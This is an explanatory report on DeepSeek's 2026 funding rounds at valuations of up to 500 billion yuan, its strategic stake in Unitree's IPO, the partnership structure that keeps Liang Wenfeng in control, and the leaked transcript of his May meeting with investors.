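# DeepSeek's funding round at a $74 billion valuation and its stake in Unitree

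## DeepSeek, Unitree and the terms used in their deals

In early August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, reopened a sale of new shares to private investors. It wanted to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 to $8 billion) at a valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). It completed the sale only in October, at about twice the planned size. *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker* (Dina, 2026) reports that in the week of the reopening, DeepSeek also invested 140.8 million yuan (about $20.8 million) in the stock-market listing of the robot maker Unitree and warned customers of a significant price rise.

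### DeepSeek and the money behind it

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023 in Hangzhou, a city in eastern China where he had studied engineering at Zhejiang University. After his studies, he and two classmates had started High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which is a fund that uses computer models to trade. By 2021 High-Flyer managed more than 100 billion yuan. It also bought an unusual amount of computing hardware for a fund. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang, reports that its first AI supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 graphics chips, and that its second cost 1 billion yuan and had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. One Chinese magazine counted no more than five companies in the country with over 10,000 such chips. DeepSeek could therefore start work without first raising money for its most expensive equipment.

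DeepSeek made its name with open-weight models that cost little to use. It publishes each model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone may download and run them. Customers who don't want to run a model themselves can pay for access through an API, an interface between their software and DeepSeek's computers. They are charged by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. In May 2024 DeepSeek cut the price of its V2 model to 1 yuan per million tokens, and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their own prices in response. In an interview that July, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that even this price left a small margin above cost.

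DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, in January 2025. Nvidia's share price then fell by more than a sixth in a day. Part of the alarm came from the reported cost of V3's full training. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company calculated this as $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure estimates what it would have cost to rent the chips for one training run, though DeepSeek already had the cluster of 2,048 chips it used. It excludes wages and the price of the chips, so a company can train a model for under $6 million on this measure and still need billions to buy machines.

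DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 in April 2026, again with open weights and again advertising its low cost. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller 284 billion. After DeepSeek made a 75% discount on the larger version permanent, that model cost roughly an eleventh as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and a thirty-fifth as much for output text, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

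DeepSeek did all this without outside shareholders, and Liang's explanation for their absence changed over time. When Yu asked him in the 2023 interview where the money for research would come from, he said that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and that he was also talking to other possible funders, with little success. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and make their return by selling them later. Liang said these firms had "the need to exit" and wanted products on the market quickly, so a laboratory that put research first would find it hard to persuade them to invest.

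In July 2024, however, he told the same interviewer, "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips, and added that "more investments do not equal more innovation." Fortune (2026) wrote that Liang had spent years refusing outside money. That fits the 2024 interview better than the earlier one, in which at least some of the reluctance came from investors.

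Reports have also differed over who funded DeepSeek. In April 2026, when DeepSeek first held talks with outside investors, The Information (2026), an American technology news site, named High-Flyer as the company's owner and source of funds. In June the site wrote that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. The difference matters little in practice, since Liang co-founded High-Flyer and, by Fortune's account, controlled nearly all of DeepSeek.

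DeepSeek funded itself until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan in its first round, including some 20 billion from Liang himself. He told investors he was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human capabilities. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, quoted a source who heard Liang tell investors that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else.

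### Unitree

A stake in a robot maker is not an obvious purchase for a company with that aim, but it was a small one. The price, 140.8 million yuan, is less than 0.3% of the sum DeepSeek was trying to raise that week. Both companies are based in Hangzhou, and the Chinese press counts them among the "Six Little Dragons", a nickname for six of the city's technology start-ups. Wang Xingxing, born in 1990, founded Unitree there in August 2016, in an office of 50 square metres. As a first-year student he had built a small two-legged robot from about 200 yuan of parts. For his master's degree at Shanghai University he built XDog, a four-legged robot that attracted buyers and investors when videos of it spread online. He then worked briefly at the drone maker DJI, whose founder, by Yu's account, had once tried to recruit Liang. Unitree sold robot dogs first and added humanoid robots in 2024, including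 the G1 at about $16,000. It is now the world's biggest maker of humanoids by sales, according to a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *China's DeepSeek to Raise Fresh Capital at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). Along with the share purchase, DeepSeek and Unitree agreed to develop AI models for humanoid robots together.

### What the financial terms mean

A funding round is a sale of new shares to a group of investors on agreed terms. DeepSeek has held two. The first, which the press also calls Series A, closed in June 2026. The second, or Series B, opened in July, stopped, resumed in August and closed in October.

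The price in a round depends on the pre-money valuation, the value that the investors put on the company before their money goes in. Add the new money and the result is the post-money valuation. The terms of August 2026 serve as an example. Suppose that DeepSeek consists of 1,000 equal shares. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, each share costs 0.5 billion. Investors who bring 50 billion yuan receive 100 newly created shares. There are now 1,100 shares, and the company has 50 billion yuan more in the bank, so its post-money valuation is 550 billion yuan, or about $81 billion. The new investors own 100 shares out of 1,100:

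new investors' stake = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money) = 50 ÷ 550 = 9.1%

The earlier owners still have all their shares, but each share is now a smaller part of the whole. Someone who held 800 of the original 1,000 shares falls from 80% to 72.7%, which investors call dilution. Press reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, but the size of the new investors' stake depends on it. If 500 billion yuan were the post-money figure, the same 50 billion would buy 10%.

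Either figure is also less certain than it looks. A few buyers agree on a price for a small part of the company, and the valuation applies that price to every share, including the large majority that nobody has offered for sale.

Shares normally carry voting rights, which let shareholders decide matters such as who sits on the board, usually in proportion to what they own. Investors can give up these rights by buying through a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and makes the decisions. The limited partners contribute money and can lose no more than they contribute. Here, an "investment partnership" is a limited partnership that holds DeepSeek shares for outside investors and has a manager from the founder's side. Most outside investors in the first round had to accept this arrangement.

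A funding round can increase an owner's voting power even as it reduces his stake. If the new investors hold their 100 shares through a partnership managed by the owner with 800 shares, he owns 72.7% of the company after the round but votes 900 of the 1,100 shares, or 81.8%, up from 80% before the round.

A lock-up is a period in which a shareholder may not sell their shares. It protects a company and its other shareholders from investors who would sell for a quick profit and push the price down. DeepSeek's first funding round had a five-year lock-up, and DeepSeek accepted a 36-month lock-up on its Unitree shares.

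An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, after which the public can trade them. Unitree held its IPO on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek Takes RMB141 Million Strategic Placement in Unitree IPO* (2026), it issued 40.45 million shares at 150.80 yuan each, which comes to 6.1 billion yuan. DeepSeek bought in through the strategic placement, the part of a Chinese IPO that the issuer reserves for selected investors. These investors accept a lock-up in exchange for a guaranteed allocation at the same issue price everyone else pays. Before a Chinese company can apply to list, it must register for and complete listing tutoring, a course of preparation supervised by a securities firm.

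Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*, by Yang, Liu and Osawa, uses this measure, and its figure implies revenue of around $42 million a month. The figure does not mean that DeepSeek earned $500 million in any year, because it assumes that revenue will stay at the latest month's level. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be several times what it collected over the previous twelve months. It also excludes costs, so it does not measure profit.

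### How the facts are known

DeepSeek publishes very little about its finances. In its V4 announcement, it asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for company news, and as of late November 2026 it had not disclosed how much the second round raised. Almost everything known about the deals comes from other parties' documents or from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

The strongest evidence comes from stock-exchange filings. DeepSeek is not listed, but some of its investors are. Listed companies must tell shareholders about significant investments and can face penalties for false statements. In July 2026 Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, disclosed in a filing that one of its subsidiaries had invested indirectly in DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) uses that filing to report that the first round raised about 50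 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. The amount DeepSeek paid for its Unitree shares also comes from an exchange filing.

A month before the Korrun filing, Jiang reported a post-money valuation of about 400 billion yuan for the same round, citing one unnamed source. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since 400 is more than 350. But the 50 billion yuan gap between them is exactly the size of the round, so someone may have mistaken a pre-money valuation for a post-money one.

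Company registry entries are the next most reliable source. Chinese companies must register their shareholders and their registered capital, and commercial services such as Qichacha make the entries searchable. Registered capital is the amount the owners have formally committed to the company, and it can be a tiny fraction of what investors pay for their shares. DeepSeek's was 19.9 million yuan after the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) used such records to identify the investors in that round and show that their partnership held 17.3% of DeepSeek. The records did not include the price they paid, so Yicai Global relied on earlier press reports for the amount raised.

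Those reports rely mostly on unnamed sources. The Information attributed its April story on DeepSeek's first talks to five people familiar with the matter, and its June story on the closing of the first round to two people with direct knowledge. Such sources are often right about what the parties are discussing, but the final terms may differ. When Bloomberg reported in August that the second round had restarted, it cautioned that the size, timing and list of investors could still change, and the size later changed. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese report from 30 October, gives the final amount as 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, but it takes both numbers from The Information and so doesn't independently confirm them.

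Leaked documents are even weaker evidence. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) is an English translation of a purported transcript, circulated on the Chinese internet, of Liang's four-hour online meeting with investors in May. Momentum Works, a newsletter publisher, says that Liang has not confirmed it. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's endpoint may be "embodiment", meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a robot. If the transcript is accurate, he told investors about an interest in robots some three months before DeepSeek bought its Unitree shares.

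## April to June 2026: DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek's first funding round began in mid-April 2026 as a sale of about $300 million of shares at a $10 billion valuation. By the time the round closed on 16 June, DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at about five times that valuation. All but one of the outside investors accepted shares without voting rights.

### The price from April to June

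Most of the rise in valuation came in the first three weeks. By 22 April the valuation had passed $20 billion, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba were in talks, according to TNW's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. DeepSeek released its V4 preview on 24 April. In early May the Financial Times reported talks at about $45 billion, with the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund as the likely lead investor. This state fund, usually called the Big Fund, has put more than $50 billion into Chinese chip companies since 2014, so investing in an AI laboratory would have taken it well outside its usual field.

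TNW gave three reasons for the rise: each well-known investor who joined the talks raised the price for the next, the prospect of a state lead investor made the shares more attractive, and investors were putting large sums into Chinese AI companies generally. The starting valuation of $10 billion also looks low next to those of DeepSeek's rivals. By Jiang's figures, in June Moonshot AI, another private Chinese laboratory, was valued at $30 billion, and the listed company Zhipu AI had a market value of $95 billion. DeepSeek had no earlier share price to start from, so part of the rise may have come from investors learning what others would pay.

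The price had largely settled by late May. On 28 May, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported a pre-money valuation of $45 billion and still named the Big Fund as lead investor. On 3 June, it reported that DeepSeek expected to raise about $7 billion at a valuation of up to $59 billion. It later covered the close of the round in *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (2026).

Liang was the largest contributor to the round, Jiang reported after it closed. The Big Fund did not lead the round, and neither it nor Alibaba was among the investors the press named in June. State money came through another fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which supplied less than 2% of the total.

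### Who invested

Most of the reported amounts come from a story The Information published on 16 June. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) repeated the story but said the agency could not immediately verify it. NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) noted that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed it. Registry entries and stock-exchange filings have since supported the list of main investors and the price. The individual amounts are still known only from press reports, except for that of Monolith, a Chinese venture capital firm.

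The table combines amounts from Wallstreetcn with those from a later recap, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Zheng, 2026). The stakes are calculated at the final valuation of 350.88 billion yuan.

| Investor | Contribution (billion yuan) | Implied stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | no new shares in the registry | yes |
| Tencent | about 10 | 2.85% | no |
| CATL, a battery maker | about 5 | 1.42% | no |
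| NetEase, a games company | about 3 | 0.85% | no |
| JD.com, an online retailer | about 3 | 0.85% | no |
| IDG Capital, an investment firm | about 3 | 0.85% | no |
| Monolith | 2.9 | 0.83% | no |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | 0.28% | yes |

These contributions add up to 47.9 billion yuan, about 3 billion less than Zheng's total of 51 billion. Smaller investors probably account for the difference. Ye (2026), in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人*, names two of them, the investment firms Shixiang and Loyal Valley Capital.

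Liang's 20 billion yuan is about 39% of the total. His control of DeepSeek comes from the way the other investors hold their shares. Dina (2026) overstated his contribution in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* by calling it "a controlling share of the raise".

### How the money reached DeepSeek

Filings by Anhui Korrun, the luggage maker, make it possible to follow one small investment all the way to DeepSeek:

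1. On 29 May a Korrun subsidiary agreed to put 40 million yuan into Tianjin Lisi Xingling, a fund that Monolith had set up four days earlier. Korrun announced the agreement in *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026).
2. The fund collected 2.9 billion yuan from its backers. By 15 July it had spent all of this on a 9.70% share of Hangzhou Chengli, an investment partnership founded in mid-May for DeepSeek's first round.
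3. Hangzhou Chengli holds 8.52% of DeepSeek's operating company.
4. Another company, Hangzhou Chengce, manages Hangzhou Chengli and decides how to vote its shares. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce.

Korrun supplied 1.38% of the money in Monolith's fund, which owns 9.70% of Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership that owns 8.52% of DeepSeek. Korrun therefore indirectly owns 0.0114% of DeepSeek. Tencent, CATL and the other large investors are also partners in Hangzhou Chengli, but Liang's company manages the partnership and casts the votes regardless of how much they paid. He used the same managing company for the second round, according to the registry data in Zhidongxi's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026).

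The partners also accepted a five-year lock-up, which would run to about June 2031 if it started at the close. The Information reported this term from unnamed sources, whereas the role of Liang's company is on the public register. Wallstreetcn notes that young companies rarely impose a lock-up, and investors actively traded shares in ByteDance and OpenAI, though neither had listed at the time. Liang's team also asked for the identity of every backer of the participating funds, so that no stake could end up with an unknown owner.

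In return, the investors get their share of any rise in DeepSeek's value, access to private financial information, and priority in later rounds. The last two are common in venture capital deals. First-round investors were able to secure allocations in the second round ahead of others, according to a source quoted in STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026).

The National AI Industry Investment Fund got different terms. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek and, according to The Information, can vote them and is exempt from the lock-up. Cailian Press's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026) confirmed the direct holding from the registry on 15 July and put it at about 0.28%.

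Other state investors did not get this treatment. Ye found state-linked investors from Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou among the backers of Monolith's fund. Together they hold about 21% of the fund, or some 610 million yuan. Like Korrun, they have no votes in DeepSeek.

### What the investors paid

In June the press gave several valuations. The Information's was "more than $50 billion", Dina gave a range of $52 billion to $59 billion and attributed it to Reuters, and Jiang's source said 400 billion yuan, or $59.2 billion. Korrun's filing of 16 July allows a much more precise answer. Monolith's fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%, so the whole company was worth:

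2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = 350.88 billion yuan

*Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around 52 billion* (Baptista, 2026) converts this to $51.82 billion. The valuation is post-money, because 0.8265% is the fund's share after DeepSeek issued the new shares. At Jiang's valuation of 400 billion yuan, the same money would have bought 0.725%.

Two other listed companies disclosed indirect stakes at about the same time, and their figures seemed inconsistent with Korrun's. By-Health, a food supplement maker, had paid 130 million yuan for 0.04% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 325 billion yuan. Andon Health, a medical device maker, had paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies 357 billion. Shanghai Securities News, in *DeepSeek估值到底多少？* (2026), asked two experts to explain the gap. Feng Bo, a partner at an investment firm, attributed it to rounding and differences in how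 the funds count fees. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, thought DeepSeek had sold shares to different groups on different terms.

Rounding is enough to explain why the companies' figures imply different valuations. A stake reported as 0.04% can be anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, so By-Health's figures fit any valuation between 289 and 371 billion yuan. Andon's figures fit any valuation between 349 and 366 billion, and Korrun's 350.88 billion lies inside both ranges. By-Health also invested through the same Monolith fund as Korrun, so the two indirectly paid the same price for their DeepSeek shares. By-Health's part of that fund works out to 0.037% of DeepSeek, which rounds to the 0.04% By-Health reported.

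The filing contains little else about DeepSeek. Korrun withheld DeepSeek's assets, revenue and net profit as trade secrets, Securities Times reported in *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). Korrun's shares rose so much faster than the market over the three trading days to 17 July that the company had to publish a notice, *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026). In the notice, Korrun described the investment as purely financial and warned that it might not recover all its money. The 40 million yuan was about 1% of Korrun's market value.

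### What Liang owns and what he controls

The most exact figures for Liang's control of DeepSeek come from the verification report on investors in the strategic placement of Unitree's IPO. Song (2026) quotes them in *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？*. Liang holds 31.0078% of DeepSeek directly and controls another 68.7129% through two partnerships, Hangzhou Chengli and the older Ningbo Cheng'en, for a total of 99.7207%.

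The remaining 0.2793% almost certainly belongs to the National AI Industry Investment Fund. This is an inference, since Song's account does not name the holder, but two checks support it. The registry lists the fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%. And the fund's reported contribution, divided by the valuation from Korrun's filing, gives the same figure to four decimal places:

0.98 ÷ 350.88 = 0.2793%

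The Information had reported a contribution of 1 billion yuan, which was probably a rounded number, since that amount would have bought 0.2850%. The match between the 0.98 billion figure and the percentages would be weaker evidence if a journalist had calculated the figure from those same percentages.

Liang's own 20 billion yuan is harder to trace. According to Ye, the round reduced his direct stake from 34% to 31.01% and Ningbo Cheng'en's from 66% to 60.19%. Both shrank by the same proportion, 8.8%, which is now the combined stake of Hangzhou Chengli and the state fund. If Liang had bought new shares at the outsiders' price, he would have gained another 5.7% of the company.

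He may have paid in April instead. TNW reported that he put personal capital into DeepSeek that month, raising its registered capital by half and his direct stake from about 1% to 34%. Or he may have given DeepSeek the money without taking shares, which would cost him little because he owns most of the company.

Either way, the investors seem to have counted Liang's money as part of the round. The outsiders paid 30.9 billion yuan for their 8.8%. Adding Liang's 20 billion gives 50.9 billion, which matches the reported total of about 51 billion. Subtracting that total from the post-money valuation leaves a pre-money valuation of 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion. That is close to the $45 billion reported in late May, so the price probably did not change in the last weeks of the talks.

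Liang's economic stake, his share of DeepSeek's value, is smaller than his voting power. TNW put it at around 84% before the round, and the sale to outsiders would have reduced that to about 77%. IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives 67.42% after the second round, which implies about 82% after the first. The estimates probably differ because the two outlets count different shares of Ningbo Cheng'en as his.

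Liang's 20 billion yuan investment had almost no effect on his control of DeepSeek. If outsiders had supplied all 50.9 billion yuan through Hangzhou Chengli, they would own 14.5% of the company instead of 8.8%, and Liang would still cast their votes.

### The argument over founder control

Liang kept control because of the kind of company he wants DeepSeek to be. People close to him say he firmly believes AI should be open source and benefit everyone, and that this made him careful about whose money he took, Wallstreetcn reports. An investor looking for a fast return has good reason to dislike open weights, because a competitor can download DeepSeek's model and sell access to it. Without votes, such an investor cannot stop DeepSeek from releasing its weights.

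The same argument applies to the long-term research that Liang, in 2023, doubted venture capital firms would fund. An investor who cannot sell before 2031 has less reason to push for decisions that would raise the valuation next year. Liang owns roughly four-fifths of the company, so he bears roughly four-fifths of the loss from a bad decision, and some investors will find that more reassuring than a board seat.

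This case holds only if Liang's intentions stay the same. None of the reported terms requires DeepSeek to publish its models. If he decided to keep the next one closed, investors who had joined because of the open models could not overrule him, and they could not sell their stakes for five years. He has changed his mind on large questions before. In 2024 he said money had never been the problem, and two years later he was raising 50 billion yuan.

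Outside investors also have no vote on more ordinary conflicts of interest. For example, if DeepSeek did business with High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, he could have an interest on both sides of the deal. No report suggests that he has abused his position, but the investors would have little to rely on beyond his good faith and the financial information he gives them, which may be limited. STAR Market Daily reported that participants in the second round received little material about DeepSeek, and that some who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate.

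The investors' eagerness is weak evidence that the structure is sound. They bought voluntarily, and the price more than quadrupled while they competed for shares, but a buyer who expects the valuation to keep rising may accept poor terms to make a profit.

In May, when the Big Fund still looked likely to lead the round, TNW warned that a state investor might bring expectations about content controls, data storage and preferred customers, and might make it harder for DeepSeek to keep releasing its models openly. The state fund ended up buying 0.28%, and Liang can outvote it on anything, but the government can regulate DeepSeek whether or not it owns shares.

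Tencent paid about ten times as much as the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund but, unlike the fund, got no vote. Official rules may explain part of the difference. STAR Market Daily reports that one state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because it was not allowed to invest through this kind of structure. If the fund was under a similar restriction, it could only have bought shares directly, and those would have come with votes. Such a restriction would not explain why the fund is the only investor free to sell.

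## July and August 2026: the second round opens, stops and restarts

DeepSeek opened talks on a second round within four weeks of closing the first. It halted them in late July, after a purported transcript of Liang's private remarks to investors spread online, and resumed them in early August. It raised its target from at least 10 billion yuan in July to 50 billion in August, at a slightly higher valuation. At the end of August, the press still described the deal as close to signing.

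### The July talks

News of the round broke on 14 July, when the Financial Times reported, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi, that DeepSeek was approaching new investors at a pre-money valuation of $71 billion and wanted at least 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion). A day later Jiang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*, put the pre-money valuation at about $70 billion. One of Jiang's sources said the talks were at an early stage and the valuation could change. Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), which looks back on the round from late October, gives the July terms as at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan.

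On those terms the round would have been small. Investing 10 billion yuan in a company worth 480 billion before the investment buys a 2.0% stake (10 ÷ 490). Outside investors in the first round had paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.8%.

DeepSeek had just raised 50 billion yuan, so it didn't obviously need another 10 billion. One of Jiang's sources said the second round came so soon because DeepSeek had let only a few selected backers into the first, and others still wanted to invest. Huxiu reported that one investor paid 5 million yuan to a go-between who claimed to be close to Liang, travelled to Hangzhou three times without meeting him, and eventually got the money back. It also reported that a state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest obtained a company email address and then heard nothing.

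Another motive was to fund an ambitious expansion, including more computing capacity, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), a Bloomberg report that Fortune republished. Investor demand better explains the small July target. The much larger August target suggests that DeepSeek also had a use for the money, because it could have satisfied a few disappointed investors by raising far less.

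### The leaked transcript

On the night of 22 July, a 42-page PDF began circulating in the Chinese AI industry. Its title describes it as the transcript of a recorded meeting between Liang and investors. Yao (2026) looked into its origin in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. According to the file, the recording was made on 20 May, shortly before investors signed up for the first round, and lasts about 3 hours 44 minutes. Someone compiled the text on 16 July, using speech recognition and then an AI tool to tidy it. The text doesn't separate Liang's words from his questioners'. Yao searched Chinese and foreign websites for the recording and found nothing.

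Some of the remarks circulated before the PDF did. The Chinese outlet Elsewhere, which had reported on the meeting in June, published 52 of them shortly before midnight on 22 July and noted that people had been passing quotations around for a month. The PDF made it possible to read the whole meeting, and Huxiu printed the full text on 23 July with a warning that names, figures and wording might be wrong. Ifeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) selected the best lines. Tencent Technology, the news service of DeepSeek's largest outside investor, arranged 118 of the remarks by subject in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*.

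In the transcript, Liang blames China's lag behind the United States almost entirely on a shortage of computing power. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quoted him as telling investors that differences in talent, models and applications all came down to it. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang estimated that his company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American laboratories and had about a twentieth of their computing power. He wanted to cut that lag to three to six months.

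Liang also said that the largest American models had roughly 800 billion active parameters, the ones used for any one token, while the most advanced Chinese models had tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model on the American scale even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. If the transcript is accurate, he was already telling investors in May that the first round would not be enough to close the gap.

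Press accounts of the leak focused on Liang's admission that Chinese AI still relies on Nvidia, whose most advanced chips the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its own AI chips, fewer than it sold to the big Chinese internet companies. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He probably meant chips that fall under the American restrictions, but neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed that he used the phrase.

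According to the same transcript, Liang was also quite optimistic about doing without Nvidia. By Zhang's account, he expected the software problems with Huawei's chips to be largely over within a year and considered Huawei's limited production the main obstacle. The headlines about reliance on Nvidia left out this half of his argument.

In Momentum Works' translation, Liang attributes the lag both to computing power and to the high-quality examples that people write or label for a model to learn from. American laboratories had started producing these examples earlier, and Chinese ones had worked on them seriously for only about half a year. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were now labelling data. In one answer Liang calls the work too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital, but two answers later he says the bottleneck is time and has little to do with money. He may have meant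 that money limits the total amount of data and time limits how fast the effort can grow, but the text doesn't make this clear.

Some passages are garbled. In the translation, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up with the "MILES/office level", and Liang answers that the "office" target is fairly certain but the other is not. The translators identify Miles in a note as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek would not need to catch up with its own software. The speech recognition software more likely mistranscribed Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's Claude models. On that reading, Liang was confident of matching Opus but would not yet promise to match the stronger Mythos.

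### Whether the transcript is genuine

Only one news organisation, National Business Daily, obtained any confirmation. Li and Wen (2026) reported there on 23 July, in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that an unnamed institution with money in DeepSeek had told them the meeting took place in May and the text's content was genuine. A participant can confirm the general content of a four-hour meeting far more easily than every figure in a text of 34,000 Chinese characters.

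Zhang noted that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the document, and Fan and Li wrote that Bloomberg had not verified it. A Bloomberg Law report of 22 May, which Yao cites, gives some support to the document's general themes. In that report, published two days after the date on the recording, anonymous sources said that DeepSeek's managers had told investors research would come before short-term sales, and that Liang had repeated his commitment to open-source models and AGI in at least one meeting. Both themes run through the transcript. However, the May report did not cover the remarks about chips, and a forger could have used it as a guide.

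Fan and Li's sources said that Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors, and they did not describe the comments as invented. Together with the confirmation in National Business Daily, this makes it likely that the meeting took place and that the transcript gives its substance. However, the transcript's exact wording, on which the remark about noncompliant chips depends, is still not safe to rely on.

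### The pause

Fan and Li reported the pause on 25 July, three days after the PDF appeared. Some prospective investors had expected to sign in the next few days, but DeepSeek told them orally that they would not. It might resume the deal later. Fan and Li's sources did not know whether everyone in the talks had received the message, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, dates the news to Friday 24 July and says Liang delivered the message himself.

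According to Fan and Li's sources, the pause stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration at the leak. They gave no other reason, and later accounts tended to leave out the words "in part". CFi wrote that Liang had also ordered a review of how DeepSeek discloses information and deals with investors, and that work on a stock-market listing would stop too. ChinaTalk wrote that Liang was reportedly furious and that he had pushed back the listing. Fan and Li wrote that IPO preparations had begun and that DeepSeek might file before the end of the year. They reported neither the review nor a delay to the listing, although CFi cited Bloomberg for its account of the leak.

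Huxiu gave a less dramatic explanation in October. It said the leak had attracted too much attention and Liang wanted to negotiate the rest of the round more quietly, which fits what DeepSeek did next.

Liang has not publicly explained what angered him, but the circumstances suggest several reasons. He had spoken to a closed group, and someone had recorded him and passed the recording on. His team checked the backers of each fund to keep out unwanted shareholders, but those checks could not stop an approved shareholder from sharing his remarks.

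The content was awkward too. A state AI fund owns shares in DeepSeek, and many in China regard the company as a national champion, but its founder appeared to say that American laboratories were a year or more ahead. The remark about noncompliant chips could interest American officials who enforce the export restrictions and displease Chinese officials who want companies to buy from Huawei. Liang had also discussed how DeepSeek sets its prices. In Li and Wen's extracts, he says that the open-source releases of Zhipu, a listed rival, feel forced, while DeepSeek releases its models by choice.

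The friction that Bloomberg's sources described was Liang's displeasure with his backers. Investors might have had their own reasons to hesitate, because Liang said in the transcript that a full turn to commercial business was very distant and that he did not believe AI model companies could keep most of the profit from AI. He also expected competition to leave China with three or four serious model developers, already charging prices low enough for a price war. These were unusual things to tell prospective investors, but no report names one who withdrew because of them, and those who joined the first round had heard them before they paid.

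The leaked recording came from a May meeting for first-round investors, but the pause also held up newcomers who were ready to sign in July and may have had nothing to do with the leak. ChinaTalk asks which member of the audience had a reason to undermine Liang, but the leaker may have had no such motive. Someone compiled the text on 16 July, two days after the first reports of the new round, when a record of Liang's views would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to invest. The PDF may therefore have been a briefing document that circulated more widely than intended, though nobody has established who produced it.

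### The restart

The pause lasted less than two weeks. On 5 August the Chinese business magazine Caijing reported that DeepSeek had restarted the round, citing several people involved in the deal. According to IT Home's summary of the story, *曝 DeepSeek 重启第二轮融资，拟募资 500 亿元* (2026), DeepSeek planned to raise 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan and to sign in late August. Both the company and the investors in talks with it wanted to keep a low profile this time.

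TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) carried the news in English on the same day, citing IT Home, so it adds no independent evidence. Bloomberg published its own report on 6 August. According to Dina's summary of that report, DeepSeek was seeking close to $8 billion at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, and Monolith, a first-round investor, was in talks to join.

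Huxiu reports that some of the institutions that had negotiated with DeepSeek in July never heard that the talks had resumed. The checks on investors also stayed strict. One investor tried to join the round through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold a particular investment. DeepSeek's side traced the money through each layer of owners and turned the investor away.

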